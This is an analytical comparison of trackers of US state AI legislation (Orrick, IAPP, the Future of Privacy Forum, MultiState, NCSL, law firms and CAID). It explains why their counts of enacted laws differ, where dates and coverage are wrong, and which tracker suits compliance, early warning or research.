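IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) compares laws duty by duty in a chart. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* summarizes selected laws that affect companies, while MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* follows bills on almost anything related to AI. Law firms publish narrower lists, such as Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation Tracker · 2026* (2026) and Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026).

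| Tracker | Enacted or pending | Subjects | Detail per law | Updates | Search and download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrick | Enacted | Broad, including criminal law and government use | Main duties and penalties | Monthly, according to Orrick | Search, filters, PDF |
| IAPP | Both | Private-sector laws that apply across industries | Marks under 12 types of duty | Dated editions, such as 3 March 2026 | Map, state directory, PDF |
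| Future of Privacy Forum | Enacted | Selected laws that affect companies | One paragraph, with sponsor and dates | Undated, with no laws from 2026 | Document with links to bills |
| MultiState | Both | Very broad, including self-driving cars | Short summaries of selected laws | Newsletter every week or two | Map by state, newsletter archive |
| Epstein Becker Green | Enacted in 2026 | Three categories | Bills listed by state | Edition for 2026 | Map with filters |
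| Steptoe | Both | Four categories | Brief summaries | Dated editions, such as 3 August 2026 | PDF |

IAPP gives each law one line and marks whether a duty falls on developers, deployers or distributors. The March 2026 edition lists only eight signed laws, from five states, above a much longer list of active bills. IAPP leaves out laws that apply only to government or to one sector, so an employer won't find New York City's bias audit law or the Illinois law on notifying employees. Privacy professionals certified by IAPP can count reading the tracker toward their continuing education.

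IAPP's dates need checking too. Its state directory, last updated on 6 October 2025, still listed 1 February 2026 as the effective date of Colorado's AI act, more than five weeks after the state had postponed it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's chart covers 27 state and city measures and one federal act. The Forum is a nonprofit that promotes "principled data practices in support of emerging technologies", so it has a policy outlook but isn't selling legal advice. The chart's summaries are easier to read than Orrick's bullets and include each bill's sponsor and the sponsor's party.

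Some of the Forum's dates are wrong. It lists Minnesota's privacy act as taking effect on 5 January 2023, but its link leads to the state's 2024 laws. Orrick gives the date as 31 July 2025. The two trackers' dates also differ by a year for a 2025 California law that bars AI systems from posing as licensed health professionals. Orrick's date of 1 January 2026 is more likely to be right, because most California laws take effect on the first of January after they pass.

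MultiState sells tracking and lobbying support to companies and advertises these services on its public pages. Its newsletter, *Weekly Updates*, came out every week from 6 February to 10 April 2026, when most legislatures were in session. From July to 20 November, it came out 12 times in about 20 weeks.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers and their staff, also tracks bills in every state. IAPP's *Five Trends in the New State AI Legislative Session* (2026) cites NCSL's count of 589 private-sector AI bills for 2025. NCSL has a stake in the subject. Its own guide, *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Hooshidary, Canada and Jacquinot), describes it as an "advocate for the interests of the states", and it opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws when Congress considered one (NCSL, 2025).

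The other law firms with trackers have much the same commercial interest as Orrick. Troutman Pepper Locke's *State Artificial Intelligence Law Tracker* covers bills and regulations on chatbots, automated decisions and disclosure of generative AI, and refers readers to the firm's blog for their effect on a "compliance program". Epstein Becker Green sorts laws into omnibus, health care and employment categories, which suits clients in those fields. Hunton and Clifford Chance also have trackers.

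A short list from a law firm can mislead. The August 2026 edition of Steptoe's tracker has four entries for enacted laws, two of which are the New York RAISE Act and its amendment. It has nothing under employment, although MultiState had reported in July that Colorado and Connecticut had both enacted rules on AI in hiring. Steptoe lists the previous year's laws in a separate document, the *2025 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), so a reader needs at least two editions to see what is in force.

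### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Published counts of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 range from about 20 to 145:

- MultiState counted 136 laws among 1,136 bills as of 21 November 2025. Its later figure for the whole year is 145 among 1,208.
- Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, put the total at roughly 100 laws in 38 states.
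- The Transparency Coalition (2025), an advocacy group, counted 73 laws in 27 states among nearly 600 bills, as of late October.
- Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, a Future of Privacy Forum report from October, tracked 210 bills in 42 states and put the share enacted at around 9%, or about 20 bills.

Most of the gap between MultiState and the Forum comes from their definitions. MultiState includes task forces, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Gluck and colleagues wanted bills that could affect private AI development and use, so they left out changes to criminal statutes, bills that mention AI only in passing, and subjects such as elections and housing.

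MultiState classifies 65 of its 136 laws as concerning deepfakes, 19 as binding only the public sector, and 26 as imposing no duties on anyone. The remaining 26 impose specific duties on private developers or deployers, which is close to the Forum's 20. The two publishers therefore roughly agree on how many laws a technology company had to worry about, even though MultiState's total is about seven times the Forum's.

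However, the Forum's 20 includes nine bills that were still on governors' desks when the report came out. Governors had signed the other 11. Gluck and colleagues also describe the enacted bills inconsistently. In the introduction, they say most of them concern government use or state investment, but they later call the same 20 "private-sector AI laws". Anyone who cites the figure should check the list of bills.

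Smaller counting rules also affect the totals. New York legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState counts such a pair twice among the bills introduced but once among the laws enacted, which makes the share of bills that become law look lower. MultiState also counts two Virginia laws signed in 2024 because they belong to that state's 2025 session.

Both sides of the argument over federal preemption cite these totals. The White House AI adviser David Sacks cited 1,200 state bills as evidence of "fifty states going in fifty different directions". The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026) replied with MultiState's figures of 136 enacted laws and 26 with direct duties. Both sets of figures are real, but the number of bills introduced is a poor measure of the burden on companies because most bills never become law.

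### Why Orrick's rows can't be counted as laws

Orrick splits laws by subject, so counting rows overstates the number of laws. In the October 2026 table, nine Connecticut rows link to SB 5. Eight summarize parts of that act, and the ninth covers the 2023 law on state agencies that SB 5 amended. All 13 Connecticut rows cover six laws, or five if an amendment to the state's privacy act isn't counted separately.

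Utah's 19 rows cover about 13 laws, because some laws have more than one row. HB 276 has four: one on labels for AI-made content, one on records of where content on state websites came from, and two on fake intimate images. The last two differ only in their scope labels, "AI Intimate Images" and "AI in Social Media & Online Platforms".

Counting rows can also give too low a total, because Orrick adds amendments to existing rows. Its main row for California's AI Transparency Act combines the original law with three later bills. MultiState counts one of those bills, AB 853, as a separate 2025 law.

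Some of the statutes are also much older than the current wave of AI legislation. Wyoming's definition of child pornography, which includes computer-generated images, dates from 2007. A Connecticut law in force since 2018 regulates surge pricing by ride-hailing companies and caps it at 2.5 times the usual fare during an emergency. Listing these laws makes sense because they can apply to AI products, but they are not evidence of recent lawmaking.

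Orrick's own totals don't solve the problem. In April 2026 Orrick advertised "200+ state AI laws" without defining what it had counted. In January it had advertised more than 160, although that month's PDF had 189 rows. The January figure may have been an estimate of the number of laws, or it may have been out of date.

### A first list of duties in one state

Orrick's tracker is the best starting point for this task. It covers criminal law, schools, insurers and state agencies as well as technology companies, and it lists penalties next to duties. The IAPP tracker excludes laws confined to one sector, so a hospital or an insurer would find almost nothing useful in it.

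The main weakness is missing laws, and a comparison with MultiState turns up several important ones:

- Minnesota banned online services from offering "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, from 1 August 2026. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation. Orrick's table had no row for the law on 26 October.
- MultiState's newsletter of 2 October reported that California had enacted the "No Robo Bosses Act", which requires human review before AI-driven dismissals, and a duty to give 60 days' notice of certain AI-related layoffs. Neither was in the October table, although Orrick had already added other new California laws, such as one on synthetic performers in advertisements.
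- By MultiState's count, 31 states regulate political deepfakes. Orrick's rows cover 23.
- At least six of the 26 laws of 2025 that MultiState identified as imposing duties on private companies have no row. They include a Nebraska limit on the use of AI to deny health care and a Nevada limit on its use to shut off utilities in an emergency. One of the six, a Colorado law on facial recognition in schools, may be absent because Orrick seems to leave out biometric laws.

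MultiState also reported in July that federal courts had blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. Orrick's row for Hawaii's law has no note about the ruling. A campaign in Hawaii should check the court's order before assuming the law is enforceable or void.

A company should therefore start with Orrick's page for the state and then search MultiState's newsletter archive for the state's name. This takes a few minutes and would have revealed the Minnesota and California omissions. When the two give different dates, as they do for Connecticut's hiring rules, the company should rely on the statute.

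### Warning of pending bills and rules

Orrick's table is the wrong tool for tracking pending bills. The firm's newsletter has a section on bills to watch, but in April 2026 it listed only one bill, which was federal.

MultiState gives much earlier warning. On 20 November 2026 it reported that Texas lawmakers had already filed more than 30 AI bills for the session that starts on 12 January 2027, including some on safety oversight and on reporting incidents with rogue AI. In June it described several bills that the New York legislature had passed and the governor had until the end of the year to sign. One would ban AI-enabled children's toys for five years. A toy company that followed only Orrick would learn of that bill after it became law, possibly with little time to redesign a product.

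The newsletter also covers events other than new statutes that change a company's deadlines. In August, Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for the state's revised AI act and its chatbot law. Neither of Orrick's October rows on those laws mentions the drafts. California's governor ordered officials to bring forward to May 2027 a framework for independent checks on AI models, but Orrick lists only the law's date of 1 January 2028.

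MultiState is also useful on federal challenges, though its short summaries leave some questions unanswered. In September it wrote that the federal government had filed no lawsuits against state AI laws. That casts some doubt on the unconfirmed report that the Justice Department had joined a case over Colorado's original act, but they could both be true, since joining another party's lawsuit is different from filing one.

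IAPP's list of active bills is better for a company that cares only about broad AI governance laws, because it leaves out most of the bills that such a company doesn't need to follow. The March 2026 edition listed Connecticut's SB 5 months before the bill's first duties began. But IAPP updates the list only every few months, so it can miss a bill's last and most important weeks.

### Comparing governance duties

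IAPP's chart is the quickest way to see which laws require measures such as impact assessments, staff training or outside audits. Colorado's original AI act has marks in eight of the 12 columns, and California's law on frontier models has marks in three. A compliance team can use these counts to estimate roughly how much new process each law would require.

The marks in IAPP's chart show only that a duty exists, and IAPP warns that a shared mark doesn't mean identical obligations. California's and New York's laws on frontier models have three marks each, but New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. IAPP's *US State AI Legislation* adds that when one bill sets separate rules for generative AI and automated decisions, as Texas's general AI law does, the chart doesn't show which duties apply to which technology.

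Orrick's rows are better for this second level of detail because they include deadlines, thresholds and penalties. But they have no common structure, so when a row doesn't mention a duty, the law may not impose it or Orrick's summary may have left it out. A team that needs a reliable comparison can use IAPP's 12 columns, find the laws through Orrick, and fill in the cells from the statutes. The March chart itself is out of date because Colorado has since rewritten its act and Connecticut has enacted SB 5.

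### A research dataset

Orrick's table contains only summaries, so a researcher who wants to analyze the text of many bills needs a database instead. The table doesn't list sponsors, votes or failed bills, so it can't be used to study which proposals succeed.

A better source is the bill tracker from CAID, a data research center at the University of Denver. It stores each bill's state, session, title and, where available, full text in DuckDB, a single-file database. A program searches the text for AI-related keywords and separates bills mainly about AI from those that match less closely. The researchers, Stefani Langehennig and Dani Roney, reconciled their results with NCSL's. In CAID's data, New York has the most bills mainly about AI, at 252, followed by California and Massachusetts with 158 each.

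A keyword search could easily miss a statute like Wyoming's, which covers "computer-generated" images but predates the current vocabulary. Orrick's lawyers found it, so their table is a useful check on whether a keyword list is too narrow. For a smaller project on laws that affect companies, the Future of Privacy Forum's reports may be enough, and the Forum lets others share and adapt them with attribution.

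### A count over time

MultiState has the most convenient series of annual bill counts. It counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. The number enacted rose from 99 in 2024 to 145 in 2025, but the share enacted fell from about 16% to 12% because introductions nearly doubled.

NCSL's narrower count of private-sector bills rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. Both series grew at least sixfold in two years, which makes the trend more credible than either total on its own.

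Legislative calendars still complicate comparisons between single years, so two-year periods are safer to compare. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so more legislatures met in 2025 than in 2024. In 23 states, lawmakers could carry unfinished bills from 2025 into 2026, so a law enacted in 2026 may have been counted as a bill in 2025.

Orrick's table doesn't work for counting the AI laws enacted each year, even after removing duplicate rows. The firm has broadened its criterion for including laws since 2024, and the table lists effective dates but not enactment dates. Colorado's governor first signed the state's AI act in 2024, but the act would count toward 2026 in the January PDF and toward 2027 in the October table.
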